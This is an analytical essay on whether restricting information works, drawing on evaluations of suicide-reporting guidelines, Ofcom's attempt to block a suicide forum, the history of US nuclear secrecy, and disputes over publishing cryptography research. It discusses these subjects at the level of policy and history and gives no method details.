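Only the first three rows show a clear improvement. The result for single-cause explanations is the least convincing of the three, because a test for small-study bias was significant (p = 0.002) and two of the more recent evaluations, from Canada and India, found that these explanations had become more common.

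The ratio of 1.33 for leaving out the method is the most relevant to technical information. If 60% of articles left it out before the guidelines, a ratio of 1.33 would mean that 80% did so afterwards. But the same ratio can describe very different changes, depending on the share of articles that left out the method at the start. *Progress towards prevention of suicide in India by improving print media reporting* (Armstrong, Haregu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of articles mentioning the method in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu fell from 92.7% in 2016 to 86.5% in 2023. In Toronto it fell from 52.7% to 17.9%, according to *Changes in Media Reporting Quality and Suicides Following National Media Engagement* (Sinyor, Ekstein and colleagues, 2024). Toronto's newspapers changed far more, yet the ratio is 1.74 for Toronto and 1.85 for Tamil Nadu, because so few articles in Tamil Nadu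 had left out the method before.

Both studies also recorded separately whether an article described the method in detail rather than just mentioning it, and neither found a significant change. The share of articles that gave details went from 12.0% to 17.0% in Toronto and from 43.1% to 38.9% in Tamil Nadu, which gives compliance ratios of 0.94 and 1.07. When a study had several measures that matched one recommendation, Scotti Requena and colleagues picked one at random. That avoids counting a study twice, but a study like Toronto's could have pulled the average up or down depending on which measure was picked.

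Guidelines seem to make newspapers mention suicide methods less often, but it is much less clear whether they reduce the amount of usable detail in print.

### Why the result for deaths settles nothing

The pooled ratio for suicides is 0.97, a fall of 3%, but the interval runs from a 16% fall to an 11% rise. The three studies' results also differ widely (I² = 98.6%), so an average of one Austrian and two Ontario studies describes neither place well.

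The way the reviewers combined the studies makes this worse. All three original studies used time-series models that allowed for existing trends. To pool them, Scotti Requena and colleagues simply compared the suicide rates before and after each guideline, which doesn't allow for those trends. For Austria, they compared the 17 years before the guidelines with the 18 years after, so the resulting ratio includes the effect of everything else that affected Austrian suicide rates between 1970 and 2005.

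The studies also don't show that guidelines have failed. Suppose that one celebrity suicide a year raises suicides by 13% for four weeks, and that good reporting prevents the whole rise. The country's yearly total would fall by only about 1%. The three studies have an uncertainty of well over 10% in either direction, so they could not detect a fall that small. A guideline could save dozens of lives a year in a large country without visibly changing the statistics.

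Members of the review team had worked on all three studies of deaths and on several of the others. They disclose this, and draw on that experience to explain the differences between countries. They think guidelines work best where journalists help to write and spread them, as in Austria and Australia, and that the guidelines did less in Canada because some media there opposed them. This is plausible, but they could not test it. They had planned to compare strong campaigns with weak ones, but many of the studies did not describe what the campaigners had done.

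They also conclude that guidelines cause no harm. The interval includes an 11% rise, so it doesn't rule out harm, although it is hard to see how leaving the method out of a report would cause more suicides.

### Toronto

In the Toronto study, newspaper coverage changed a lot without a clear change in deaths. In November 2015 Canadian suicide researchers began a campaign of forums, conference sessions, new guidelines and informal talks with journalists. Sinyor and colleagues compared 450 articles from the six years before the campaign with 218 from the three years after November 2018, when its main activities had ended. Besides the fall in mentions of the method, the share of articles with a photograph of the person who had died dropped from 17.1% to 0.5%. The share that told readers about sources of help in the community rose from 1.1% to 28.0%.

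Part of this improvement may come from a change in what newspapers covered. Before the campaign, 78% of the articles dealt with a particular person's death or suicidal crisis, and afterwards only 34% did, as research and public policy took up more of the coverage. If newspapers mention methods only in articles about a particular person, the share of those articles that mentioned one fell from about 67% to 52%. That improvement is about half the size of the overall one.

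Before the campaign, 237 articles mentioned the method and 54 described it in detail. Afterwards, 39 mentioned it and 37 described it in detail. Assuming that every detailed description also counted as a mention, passing mentions fell from 183 to 2, while detailed descriptions fell by only about a third.

Suicides in the Toronto area fell 11%, from an average of 70.1 a month before the later period to 62.2 during it. The time-series estimate was 5.4 fewer deaths a month, with a plausible range from about 12 fewer to 1 more (p = 0.12). This may be a real effect that the study was too small to confirm. But the later period also included much of the pandemic. The model adjusted for unemployment, and higher unemployment was associated with fewer suicides, the opposite of what is usually expected. This is probably because unemployment jumped in 2020 and suicides did not. If so, the adjustment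 may have distorted the estimate of the campaign's effect.

Sinyor and colleagues suspect that newspapers still published too few stories of survival for deaths to fall clearly. Such stories made up under 4% of articles in 2020–2021, compared with 9% in Austrian newspapers in 2005. They may be right, but they didn't test this explanation, and it could be offered after almost any disappointing result.

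In 2014 a group of Canadian journalists published a rival set of guidelines, *Mindset*, which denied that reports lead to imitation and told reporters to cover suicides the way they cover murders. Over the following months, detailed descriptions of methods and sensational reporting became more common. The two groups later worked together, and the journalists changed their advice on imitation. Counting the countries that have guidelines would not show any of this.

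### Voluntary advice and a legal restriction

Voluntary compliance in India was uneven. The Press Council of India adopted WHO's advice in 2019. By 2023 one English-language newspaper in Tamil Nadu, *The Hindu*, had cut the share of its suicide stories that mentioned the method from 85.7% to 14.3%, though the later figure comes from only 14 articles. Armstrong and colleagues found almost no improvement at any of the Tamil-language papers, which published most of the stories, so readers could still get the same information there.

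A German campaign in 2019 ran into the same difficulty. Arendt and colleagues invited 63 newsrooms to take online training built around a short video, and 22 took part. They found evidence of better reporting in 4,015 German press articles, but described the evidence for fewer suicides as "tentative". They analysed the press as a whole rather than comparing the 22 newsrooms with the 41 that declined. That comparison would have been better evidence of whether the training caused the improvement, although editors who accepted were probably more interested in the subject from the start. Improvements may also fade. The same researchers describe an American evaluation in which sensational headlines and speculation about causes returned to their original level.

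Guyana has a law that restricts the reporting of suicides. In *Impact of media interventions on the quality and quantity of suicide media*, Shaw, Thomas and colleagues (2025) know of no other country with such a restriction in force. However, New Zealand's Coroners Act also limits what people may publish about the method of a suicide. Shaw, Thomas and colleagues identified 1,670 newspaper articles from 2013 to 2023 and assessed 545 of them. The number of reports fell and stayed down, which they associate with the law and with a prominent training programme for journalists. Newspapers also mentioned the method less often and gave contact details for support services more often.

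The study attributes the better quality of reporting to years of continuous work with the media rather than to the strength of any single measure, so the law may have added little beyond reducing the number of stories. Because the study did not measure deaths, it does not show whether the law prevented suicides or whether a ban prevents more of them than a voluntary guideline.

### The 139 lives in Australia

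One widely quoted estimate comes from a model, not from an observed fall in suicides. In *Cost-effectiveness of media reporting guidelines for the prevention of suicide*, Flego, Reifels and colleagues (2022) estimate that Mindframe, Australia's national programme for responsible reporting, prevents 139 suicides over five years, with an uncertainty interval from 55 to 252. Sinyor and colleagues cite this estimate alongside the Austrian and German findings.

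The model uses the 2020 meta-analysis's estimate that suicides rise by 13% after a celebrity suicide. It assumes that one celebrity suicide occurs each year, that without guidelines it would raise Australian suicides by 13% for 28 days, and that Mindframe prevents the entire rise. Australia had 3,318 suicides in 2019, which the model converts to about 259 in 28 days. Dividing 259 by 1.13 gives 229, so the estimated saving is 30 lives. The estimate for 2018 is 28. Adding four years at 30 lives each to the 28 for 2018 gives 148, which falls to 139 after the model discounts later years by 3% a year.

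So the estimate is the size of the Werther effect, counted as a reduction in suicides instead of an increase. It can't show whether Mindframe works, because the model assumes that it works perfectly. The interval from 55 to 252 covers uncertainty about the size and length of the celebrity effect, but not the possibility that the guidelines remove only a tenth of it. The model also reduces the 259 suicides as if they were the number to expect without Mindframe, but they are an ordinary month's share of deaths that occurred while it was already running.

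Other assumptions lower the model's estimate of the benefit. Australian media covered about seven prominent Western suicides a year between 2016 and 2020, but the model includes only one. It also leaves out suicide attempts and any benefit from better coverage of people who aren't famous.

The paper's break-even estimate is more useful. Mindframe costs about A$6.3 million over five years, and it would pay for itself by preventing between 2 and 32 suicides in that time, depending on the dollar value placed on a life. Two of the paper's authors work for the organisation that runs Mindframe, but this estimate doesn't rely on the figure of 139.

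### Blocking a suicide forum

Newspaper guidelines apply to editors who mostly want to avoid causing deaths, but an online publisher may have the opposite attitude. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, has spent more than a year trying to keep people in the UK away from a suicide forum with a US-based operator. The forum carried instructional material, some of which the operator had pinned or reposted. Blocking it is therefore a closer test of restricting know-how than the Vienna guidelines were, though a block also removes the encouragement that members gave one another.

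Ofcom opened its *Investigation into an online suicide discussion forum* (2025) on 9 April 2025, weeks after the relevant duties under the Online Safety Act came into force. On 1 July the forum began blocking visitors from the UK, at first with a message on its landing page that promoted ways round the block. In November the charity Samaritans found that people in the UK could reach the forum through a copy at another address. Registered members could also still log in from the UK. In May 2026 Ofcom fined the operator £950,000 and prepared to ask a court to order internet providers to block the site.

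The forum then closed the route for registered members. Ofcom announced in *Online suicide forum investigation and review of enforcement powers* (2026), published on 20 July, that the vast majority of people in the UK could no longer get in and that it had no legal steps left. A court can order a block only while a site is breaking the rules, and the forum had stopped breaking them by shutting out most British users. Some people could still get round the forum's own block, and for technical reasons a very small number of existing members could get in without trying to get round it. The operator had not paid the fine. Major search engines had removed their links to the forum.

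Campaigners condemned the decision (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK watchdog's online suicide forum enforcement hits jurisdictional limits*). The Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide-prevention charity that has worked with bereaved families and survivors of the forum, had already criticised the delay. The foundation links at least 164 UK deaths to the forum (*Ofcom fines online suicide forum*). These people might have died even without the forum, but it did reach people in serious danger.

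The action has clearly made the forum harder to reach, but its effect on deaths is unknown. The block could help someone who looks for the forum during a short crisis and gives up when they can't find it. It helps established members least, because they know what they are looking for and may already have read the instructions. A before-and-after study of UK deaths would be difficult because the block came in stages and had gaps for most of its first year, so access did not stop on a single date.

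Ofcom has since asked for stronger powers. In October 2026 its head of online safety suggested in a letter to a House of Lords committee (Griffiths, 2026, *Online Safety Act*) that courts should be able to issue blocking orders in advance against sites that have withdrawn from the UK but could easily return. He also proposed orders that extend automatically to copies of a blocked site, a lower threshold for urgent temporary orders, and blocking as a penalty for unpaid fines. By then Ofcom had fined 11 providers a total of more than £7 million under the Online Safety Act, and two had paid a total of £135,000. Parliament would have to change the law to adopt these proposals. Even then, the forum would stay online for the rest of the world, because a British court order would bind only the companies that provide access to it from the UK.

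## Nuclear classification: the historical record

A government has far more control over its own weapons programme than Ofcom has over a website run from another country. It can choose who works on the programme, swear them to secrecy and imprison them if they talk. The United States has used these powers since the Second World War to try to keep nuclear weapons knowledge from its rivals. Enough of the old secrets are now public for historians to see where the effort failed and, less clearly, where it may have helped.

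### How officials classify and declassify

Under the Obama administration's classification order, information is open until an authorised official classifies it. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could do, and must not classify the information if there is significant doubt about the need to. Officials may not classify anything to hide lawbreaking or mistakes, or to avoid embarrassment.

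Relatively few people make these original decisions. Anyone else who quotes or summarises classified material has to copy its markings onto the new document, so the number of classified documents grows. *Loose Talk* (Shapin, 2021) gives 53,425 original classification decisions in 2015 and 52.8 million copied ones, nearly a thousand for each original.

A document's classification level (Confidential, Secret or Top Secret) determines what clearance a reader needs. Under the need-to-know rule, the reader must also need the information for their work, so an engineer with a Top Secret clearance who works on submarines has no right to read Top Secret files about satellites.

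Records of permanent historical value lose their classification automatically at the end of the year they turn 25. Agency heads can exempt information that would help someone develop, produce or use weapons of mass destruction. Most exemptions lapse after 50 years, but key design concepts for such weapons can stay secret for 75 years, or longer if an interagency panel agrees.

### Secret from the start

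Restricted Data, the separate category for nuclear weapons, dates from the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Congress defined it as all data about making or using atomic weapons, producing the material that fuels them, or using that material to generate power. People call such information "born classified" because it belongs to the category from the moment someone produces it (Quist, *Security Classification of Information*).

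| | Ordinary classification | Restricted Data |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Presidential order | Act of Congress |
| Whose information | The government's | Anyone's |
| Starting point | Open until an official classifies it | Secret until an official decides otherwise |
| Expiry | Usually automatic, after 25 years at most | None, so officials have to declassify it |

Congress reinforced the last of these differences in December 2025. The U.S. Code's *Review of certain documents before declassification and release* (2025) bars the Energy Department from automatically declassifying records if doing so could release Restricted Data.

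The difference in starting point matters less in practice than the phrase "born classified" suggests. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Introduction* to the rules, new information that fits the definition counts as secret only until the director of the Energy Department's classification office rules on it. Under the same code's *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI* (RD stands for Restricted Data), the director considers whether experts already know the information, whether it would significantly help an adversary or a terrorist, and whether the public would benefit from it. If significant doubt remains, the director cannot classify it. Basic science and most civilian reactor technology are presumed open, while detailed weapon designs and the critical steps in making nuclear material are presumed secret.

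The power over private information is more unusual. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can use it, and they must do so in writing and publish a notice. One such notice, in the Federal Register (2001), covers parts of a laser process for enriching uranium (raising the share of the isotope that can fuel a reactor or a bomb). An Australian company had been developing the process since 1992. The owners did not contest the decision, according to Secrecy News (2001), so the case is little evidence of what would happen if an inventor refused. Secrecy News later issued a correction citing an official who recalled at least one other case, also involving lasers.

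An early draft of the law was much narrower. It left basic science free and restricted only technical information, but legislators found it hard to draw the line between the two. Then, in early 1946, while a congressional committee was working on the bill, the general in charge of the bomb project leaked news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. Wilson (2021) argues in *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* that the category of Restricted Data might never have existed without that leak.

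Some officials and scientists wanted to control uranium and the plants that process it, rather than knowledge. A 1946 government report proposed international control of the materials, which would make secrecy about the science unnecessary. Ore and factories are much harder to hide or smuggle than information. The plan failed for political reasons, and Congress chose to guard the knowledge. Over the following decades, governments came to control materials as well.

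### The physicists' silence

Scientists began restricting nuclear information before any government asked them to. Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938, and within months physicists elsewhere found that each split releases more neutrons, which might split more atoms in a chain reaction. In February 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee at Columbia University, began asking colleagues in the United States, Britain and France to stop publishing on the subject. Under his proposal, they would still send papers to journals to establish who had discovered what first, but editors would hold the papers back.

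Most of the American and British physicists in the field were willing to withhold their results, and the editors of the main journals were willing to cooperate. But Frédéric Joliot, who led the French work, refused, and his team published its neutron measurements that spring. Quist attributes the failure mainly to poor communication with Joliot, and adds that not all the Americans agreed either. Within days of a French paper in April, the chemist Paul Harteck and his assistant wrote to the German army about the possibility of nuclear explosives. They might have written anyway, since the original discovery was German, but withholding results in New York achieved little while the French team kept publishing.

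The physicists finally got a working system in June 1940, when Gregory Breit persuaded the National Research Council to set up a review committee. Authors sent their fission papers to Breit's group, which circulated the sensitive ones to a few researchers and promised eventual publication under the original date. The letters announcing the discovery of plutonium, for instance, did not appear until 1946 (Bernstein, *Secrets*). This form of managed access removed the main reason to refuse to cooperate, the fear of losing credit.

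Quist thinks the most important withheld paper was the one reporting that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, wrongly concluded that graphite was unsuitable, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. He argues that their project might have gone very differently if they had seen the American result.

The case that this silence was a great success is weaker than it looks, because some Germans already knew what the Americans were hiding. The historian Mark Walker has pointed out that another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, traced the error to impurities in the graphite and reported this to the army. The army judged that sufficiently pure graphite would cost too much and stayed with heavy water. Publishing the correct figure would also have removed only one of the project's obstacles. According to The National Interest's *Is Nuclear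 Secrecy Worth the Costs?*, the Germans did not think anyone could build a bomb during a world war, so they were not looking for an American one.

Withholding a paper also could not stop someone else from having the same idea. In 1940, Louis Turner of Princeton held back a paper on how a reactor could produce plutonium. That July, the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker sent the German army a report proposing a similar way to make a new explosive material.

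The silence also alerted a Soviet physicist to the work it was meant to hide. In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov, who was serving in the air force, searched foreign journals in a university library for reactions to a discovery he had published in 1940. He found none, and noticed that the leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet project (Holloway, *Stalin and the Bomb*, 1994). Soviet spies had been reporting on the British bomb project since the autumn of 1941, so Flyorov's letter was at most one of several reasons the government restarted its uranium research later in 1942.

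Flyorov learned from the missing papers that other people took the idea of an atomic bomb seriously, but he learned nothing technical. The physicists who withheld the papers could have concealed their interest only by continuing to publish something harmless on fission.

### Wartime secrecy and the spies

The army took over the American project in 1942. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, insisted that nobody know more than their own job required. The historian Alex Wellerstein, whose *Restricted Data* (2021) is the main history of the subject, estimates that perhaps 1% of the project's employees knew before Hiroshima that they were working on an atomic weapon. By Groves's count, officials had told seven members of Congress about the project. Harry Truman, the vice-president, learned of it only when he became president in April 1945, and Stalin already knew by then from his spies.

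In *Roundtable Review 15-11* (Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues, 2023), a discussion with Wellerstein about his book, Jonathan Hunt relates that Groves later admitted to Congress that his censors were better at preventing leaks to the press, allies and legislators than at catching spies. The project needed so many physicists and chemists that it was bound to hire some who sympathised with the Soviet Union. Groves knew that some had communist connections, but strict political tests would have excluded people he could not replace.

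The Manhattan Project's leaders wanted to keep it secret from Congress because they feared that legislators would cut off its funding. But wartime secrecy failed to keep weapons knowledge from the Soviet Union, the hostile state that was looking for it. Germany and Japan did not learn the secret, but they were not looking for it, so their cases are weak evidence that secrecy works.

It is harder to say how much the Soviet Union gained. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the bomb, passed on a great deal about its design, though he seems to have known little about plutonium production. Wellerstein concludes that espionage sped up the Soviet bomb by little, if at all. In an interview with D'Agostino (2021), he says that Soviet scientists used Fuchs's data as a goal and to check and coordinate their own work, rather than as a blueprint. Written information is rarely enough for such a technology,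 because people need practical skill to use it and an industry to supply them. For example, the roundtable cites the historian Michael Gordin's point that Soviet solder, epoxies and washers differed from American ones, so engineers had to test their properties afresh even where they had the full American details.

Holloway puts the gain higher. He thinks the Soviet Union, which tested its first bomb in August 1949, could have done so by 1951 or 1952 without its spies. If he is right, perfect secrecy would have extended the American monopoly from four years to six or seven. That is a substantial delay, but no real security system was likely to achieve all of it.

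### Releasing some facts to protect others

The bombing of Hiroshima revealed the biggest secret, that an atomic bomb worked. Days later the American government published the Smyth Report, an official history of the project by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. It covered the basic physics of chain reactions, the main techniques for producing fissile material and the organisation of the work. The report had sold more than 103,000 copies by the end of 1946, and Soviet scientists read it avidly in translation.

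Officials justified the release by saying that everything in the report was already common knowledge in the field, would soon come out anyway, or was not essential for another country to build a bomb. They also hoped to satisfy the public's curiosity so that people would not look for more information. Publishing some facts with official approval also showed the project's thousands of former employees the limits of what they could discuss.

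The Smyth Report concentrated on physics, which competent foreigners could work out for themselves. It said much less about the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering that had taken the Americans so much effort. Bernstein thinks it mainly revealed how hard it was to produce the materials for a bomb. If so, the report may have discouraged some governments and helped others, although the record contains no clear example of a country that gave up after reading it.

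The report's effect on the Soviet project is impossible to isolate because Soviet scientists also had material from Fuchs and other spies. As a public account, it would have helped them check whether the stolen information was genuine. But the Soviet project had started years before, and it needed uranium and factories as well as information.

Because the published story was mostly about physics, the selection also unintentionally led the public to think that the bomb depended on a secret physics formula that a spy could steal. Winston Churchill understood the matter better when he told the House of Commons in November 1945 that the Americans should protect their practical production methods, which scientists or diplomats could not send over as formulas. The belief in a secret formula made it easier for Congress to pass, and later to defend, a law that focused on guarding knowledge.

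### The gas centrifuge

Gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, are a harder case for the view that secrecy doesn't matter. A centrifuge plant can supply civilian power stations or bombs, and it is relatively cheap to build and easy to hide, so written designs should be at least as useful here as anywhere else.

An engineer brought the design of the modern centrifuge to the West in his memory. According to Bernstein, Soviet forces captured Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer, at the end of the war and put him to work on centrifuges, about which he knew nothing. Starting with one antiquated machine and some outdated literature, he developed a design far more efficient than the wartime American version. The Soviet Union released him in 1956. At a conference in the Netherlands the next year, he realised that his machine was far better than anything on show, and he joined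 the Western industry.

From about 1960 the American government pressed its allies to keep centrifuge work secret. Britain had accepted American restrictions in exchange for American data. By 1968 its technology minister, Tony Benn, was complaining in his diary that Britain could not pass its nuclear technology to anyone without American permission. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands still built centrifuges together through a joint company, URENCO, so more people in more places, including employees of private contractors, needed access to the secret.

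One of these was Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked for a Dutch contractor to URENCO in the 1970s. Secrecy had kept the centrifuge designs from Pakistan for about 15 years, but Khan had authorised access, and he stole blueprints and took them home. Pakistan used centrifuges to make material for nuclear weapons, and Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

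The theft is good evidence that the information was valuable. Pakistan gained designs that had taken European engineers years to develop, and three other governments paid for them. But Khan had also worked in the industry and knew its suppliers, and his customers bought components and advice as well as designs. Nobody can say how much the designs alone would have helped.

The later histories of Khan's customers suggest that having the designs doesn't determine whether a country builds a bomb. North Korea built nuclear weapons, but its first test, in 2006, used plutonium, so it did not need Khan's centrifuges to get that far. Libya bought a great deal of equipment but never got a working enrichment plant, and it gave up its programme in 2003 after negotiations with Britain and the United States. Iran installed many modified versions of Zippe's centrifuge and has spent decades in disputes over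 inspections and sanctions, but it has not tested a bomb. All three had access to similar technology, but their industries, their politics and the pressure on them differed.

### The *Progressive* case

People can also work out nuclear secrets on their own, without stealing documents as the thief did in the centrifuge case. In 1969 the physicist Keith Brueckner, working on laser fusion with a private company, applied for three patents and learned that the government considered his ideas classified. Weapons scientists had already come up with them, but because that work was secret, Brueckner could argue that his invention was independent and perhaps even came first. He filed a dozen more applications, and the two sides eventually compromised.

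Howard Morland, a journalist and activist with little training in physics, took this much further. He wanted to show that the government's secrecy about the hydrogen bomb served mainly to shut the public out of the debate. He interviewed weapons scientists and read publications such as encyclopaedias, including an article by Edward Teller, a co-inventor of the bomb. In 1979 he wrote an article for *The Progressive*, a small left-wing magazine, on how the bomb worked.

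The Energy Department could say nothing and hope that few people noticed the article, or it could try to stop publication and so reveal that Morland was roughly right. It first offered to remove the sensitive parts, but the editors refused. According to Hunt, they wanted a fight over censorship to draw attention to their cause. The government sued, and in March a federal judge temporarily barred the article.

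The government then had to show in court that the material was accurate, dangerous and still secret. Secrecy was the hardest to prove because so much information was already in libraries. "Nobody really knew, and nobody could know, what was out there," one government lawyer admitted. In September a newspaper printed a letter from another amateur researcher containing much the same information, and the government dropped the suit. *The Progressive* ran the article in its November issue.

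The government dropped the case before the appeal court could rule on the concept of Restricted Data, so Hunt is mistaken in writing that an appeal court opinion invalidated it. The regulations for Restricted Data, including the power to classify private information, were still in force in August 2026. No higher court has settled whether the government can stop a private citizen from publishing an article like Morland's.

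The lawsuit delayed publication by about half a year and made an obscure article famous. Harris (2021), in *How nuclear information has been hidden*, argues that this pattern weakened the secrecy system from the 1970s onwards more than any individual's efforts did. Officials had seen the danger long before. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission made *Scientific American* destroy several thousand copies of an issue containing an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. Bethe had been careful to include nothing secret, but the commission thought that such an article by someone of his standing was revealing in itself. It later made "no comment" its standard response to what private citizens published, and the Energy Department still has such a policy.

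There is no sign that Morland's article helped anyone build a hydrogen bomb. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, China and France had all tested one by 1968. Any other country first had to make an atomic bomb, which takes a large industry. So the article may have been harmless because few countries could use it. If so, a similar leak about a technology that needs only a laptop could have been a disaster. Wellerstein makes a similar distinction when he says that the code of a computer virus is already the finished product.

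### What a delay is worth

Wellerstein thinks that secrecy rarely decides whether a country gets nuclear weapons. Countries have succeeded or failed at building them mainly because of politics, cost, treaties, allies and enemies, and seldom because they had or lacked information that someone could write down. He told an interviewer that secrecy may only "slow things down a little bit", and that he was not sure it was very effective even at that. He would rather rely on limits that work even when everybody knows the science.

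In the Nth Country Experiment, a government test in the 1960s, young physicists without access to secrets produced a credible bomb design. Bernstein, who once worked at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, thinks the necessary information has long been in circulation and the materials are much harder to get.

But a small delay can be very useful. Wellerstein himself gives the best argument for secrecy, that it may make a weapons programme slower and more expensive and so leave more time for diplomacy. He doesn't think the argument is crazy, though he says evidence for it is hard to find.

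How many countries a delay keeps from getting the bomb depends on how likely their programmes are to end early. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose ten countries are each five years from a bomb, and each programme has a 10% chance per year of ending early because of a treaty, an inspection, foreign pressure or a change of government. On average, about 5.9 of the ten will get the bomb. If secrecy adds two years to each programme, the average falls to 4.8, about one country fewer. If the yearly chance is only 2%, the same delay lowers the average from 9.0 to 8.7. If no programme ever ends early, all ten countries still get the bomb, but two years later.

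The value of secrecy depends on what other people do during the delay it causes. Export controls can make secrecy more valuable, because a country that has to develop its own parts takes longer and is more likely to get caught. Libya is roughly an example of a useful delay, since its programme was still far from a bomb when its government decided to trade it away. But the delay that mattered there did not come from secrecy, because Libya had already bought the designs and lacked the ability to build and run the machines.

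Disclosure is also irreversible, whereas an official who keeps a fact secret can still release it later. Wellerstein sees the logic of withholding any single fact, because releasing one measurement of a material's properties, for example, seldom brings large benefits and might conceivably help a hostile state. But applying the same reasoning to every fact produces an enormous number of secrets, most of them unimportant.

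### Where the reviewers disagree

Reviewers have taken different lessons from Wellerstein's book, partly because he gives no firm verdict himself. He writes "I still don't know" about whether nuclear secrecy works, and says he may never know. Two pages later he calls the value of secrets "overblown". Shapin quotes him elsewhere as saying that the government could abolish all of this secrecy tomorrow without making the world measurably more dangerous. These statements are hard to reconcile unless he means that secrecy has probably achieved little but he can't prove it.

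Shapin is more definite. He thinks events have vindicated the early sceptics who said this knowledge could never be effectively restricted. He argues that the Soviet Union and China could both have developed the bomb without espionage, and that security depended on material and the skill to handle it. His argument is strong for large states with many good physicists, but weaker for countries like Pakistan, which might have taken much longer without the stolen designs.

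In the roundtable, Sam Lebovic and Kaeten Mistry find Wellerstein's caution disappointing. They argue that trying to keep the bomb secret helped worsen relations with the Soviet Union and so contributed to the arms race that secrecy was meant to prevent. If they are right, secrecy increased the number of would-be users. They also think Wellerstein dismisses international control of the bomb too quickly.

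Eglė Rindzevičiūtė, who introduces the roundtable, disagrees with them. She thinks it very unlikely that the Soviet Union would have supported international control in the 1940s, given Stalin's paranoia and his own reasons for secrecy. The Soviet scientists who built the bomb were loyal to the regime and determined not to lose the race. Her argument is stronger, because Stalin had already started a bomb project during the war, when the Soviet Union and the United States were allies. American secrecy may have added to his suspicions, but there is little reason to think that openness would have persuaded him to stop.

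### Why the record cannot settle the question

Successful secrecy may leave no record, or leave one that historians don't recognise. For example, a government might have considered building a bomb in 1965, found that it didn't know how to make the fissile material, and dropped the idea, recording only that the project looked too expensive. Its lack of information would have added to the expense, but historians couldn't tell by how much.

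Historians also see only what officials have released. Wellerstein chose to work without a clearance so that he could publish whatever he found. If the American government has evidence that a foreign programme stalled because it lacked a particular fact, that evidence would be among the last things it declassified, because releasing it would show the foreign government what it was missing.

The effect of secrecy is also hard to isolate because the American government restricted materials at the same time as information. Groves tried to monopolise the world's uranium while running the wartime secrecy system, and later governments added export controls, treaties and inspections. A country that could not get the designs usually could not get the equipment either. If it failed to build a bomb, either restriction or both could have been the reason.

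The closest thing to a separate test came in the 1950s, when the United States deliberately released much of its nuclear knowledge to promote civilian power. Material for a 1955 conference in Geneva filled 16 volumes, and a second conference three years later added 33 more. The number of nuclear power plants rose from 17 in four countries in 1960 to 253 in 22 countries in 1980. Most of those countries never built a bomb, so a lack of general nuclear knowledge was evidently not the only thing holding them back. But officials had released the facts they thought safest and kept weapon design and enrichment secret. They were therefore able to release a large part of the subject without causing a rush to build bombs, but it is unknown what would have happened if they had released the rest.

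## Publication disputes in cryptography and virus research

American officials could keep most nuclear weapons work secret because the government employed or contracted the people who did it. Academic cryptographers and virologists expected to publish. Officials who wanted something withheld usually had to ask, and the researchers or their editors could refuse.

### The NSA and the universities

The National Security Agency (NSA) deciphers foreign governments' messages and protects American ones. In the mid-1970s, university researchers began publishing their own research on cryptography. Their most important idea was public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first sharing a secret key.

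In 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) received a letter warning that presenting several papers on new encryption methods at its upcoming symposium might violate the arms export law. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that the writer gave only his home address but worked for the NSA. The agency's director denied trying to suppress research, and a Senate committee found that the man had acted on his own. The IEEE held the symposium anyway. Professors presented some of their graduate students' papers to secure the universities' legal backing, and the government took no action.

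Patent law gave officials more power. In 1978 the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee, to keep his encryption device secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The order included no reason or end date. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. Both cases caused public controversy, and the government withdrew the orders within the year, Davida's after about two months.

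The NSA also reviewed grant proposals for the National Science Foundation. In the summer of 1980 it objected to proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the three inventors of RSA, the best-known public-key method, which had been in print since 1978. The NSA said that publishing the likely results would seriously harm national security, and invited both men to discuss NSA funding instead. The foundation funded them anyway, but Adleman's grant required him to submit any results that might need classifying and wait up to 60 days before publishing them. Rivest's university, MIT, rejected that wording, and his grant came through only in September 1981.

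### Voluntary review

According to The Encryption Compendium, an online digest of writing on encryption policy, the NSA tried to get Congress to limit the publication of cryptography research, failed, and turned to voluntary review. A study group of academics and the NSA's general counsel worked out the terms. Authors would send papers to the agency when they submitted them to a journal, and the agency would explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a five-member committee. Nobody had to take part or accept the result.

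Davida was the only member of the group to dissent. He objected that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge useful in real systems, and that a voluntary scheme might lead to a compulsory one.

By 1982 the agency had reviewed about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, which it settled with the authors. The field published fewer than 100 papers a year at the time, so a good share of it was cooperating. Wallerstein doubted that the model would transfer easily to other sciences, because cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew one another, and an agency that understood their work.

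The NSA may have objected to few papers because most were harmless, or because it saved its influence for the worst cases. Either way, the scheme was poorly suited to the paper the agency feared most, a "blockbuster" reporting a radical breakthrough. Its author would have the strongest reason not to wait, and colleagues and journal referees would already have copies.

Secrecy had already failed to contain one breakthrough, public-key cryptography. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, had worked out the main ideas by 1973 and told nobody outside government. American academics found them independently within about four years. The British government acknowledged the earlier work only in 1997, long after the ideas had become public.

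### Export controls

The NSA had coherent reasons for wanting restrictions. Foreign governments might adopt encryption it could not break, or notice weaknesses in the encryption they already used. New theory could also shorten the useful life of American equipment, which stayed in service for decades. Requiring export licences addressed the first worry more directly than reviewing papers did, because foreigners who wanted strong encryption mostly wanted a finished product.

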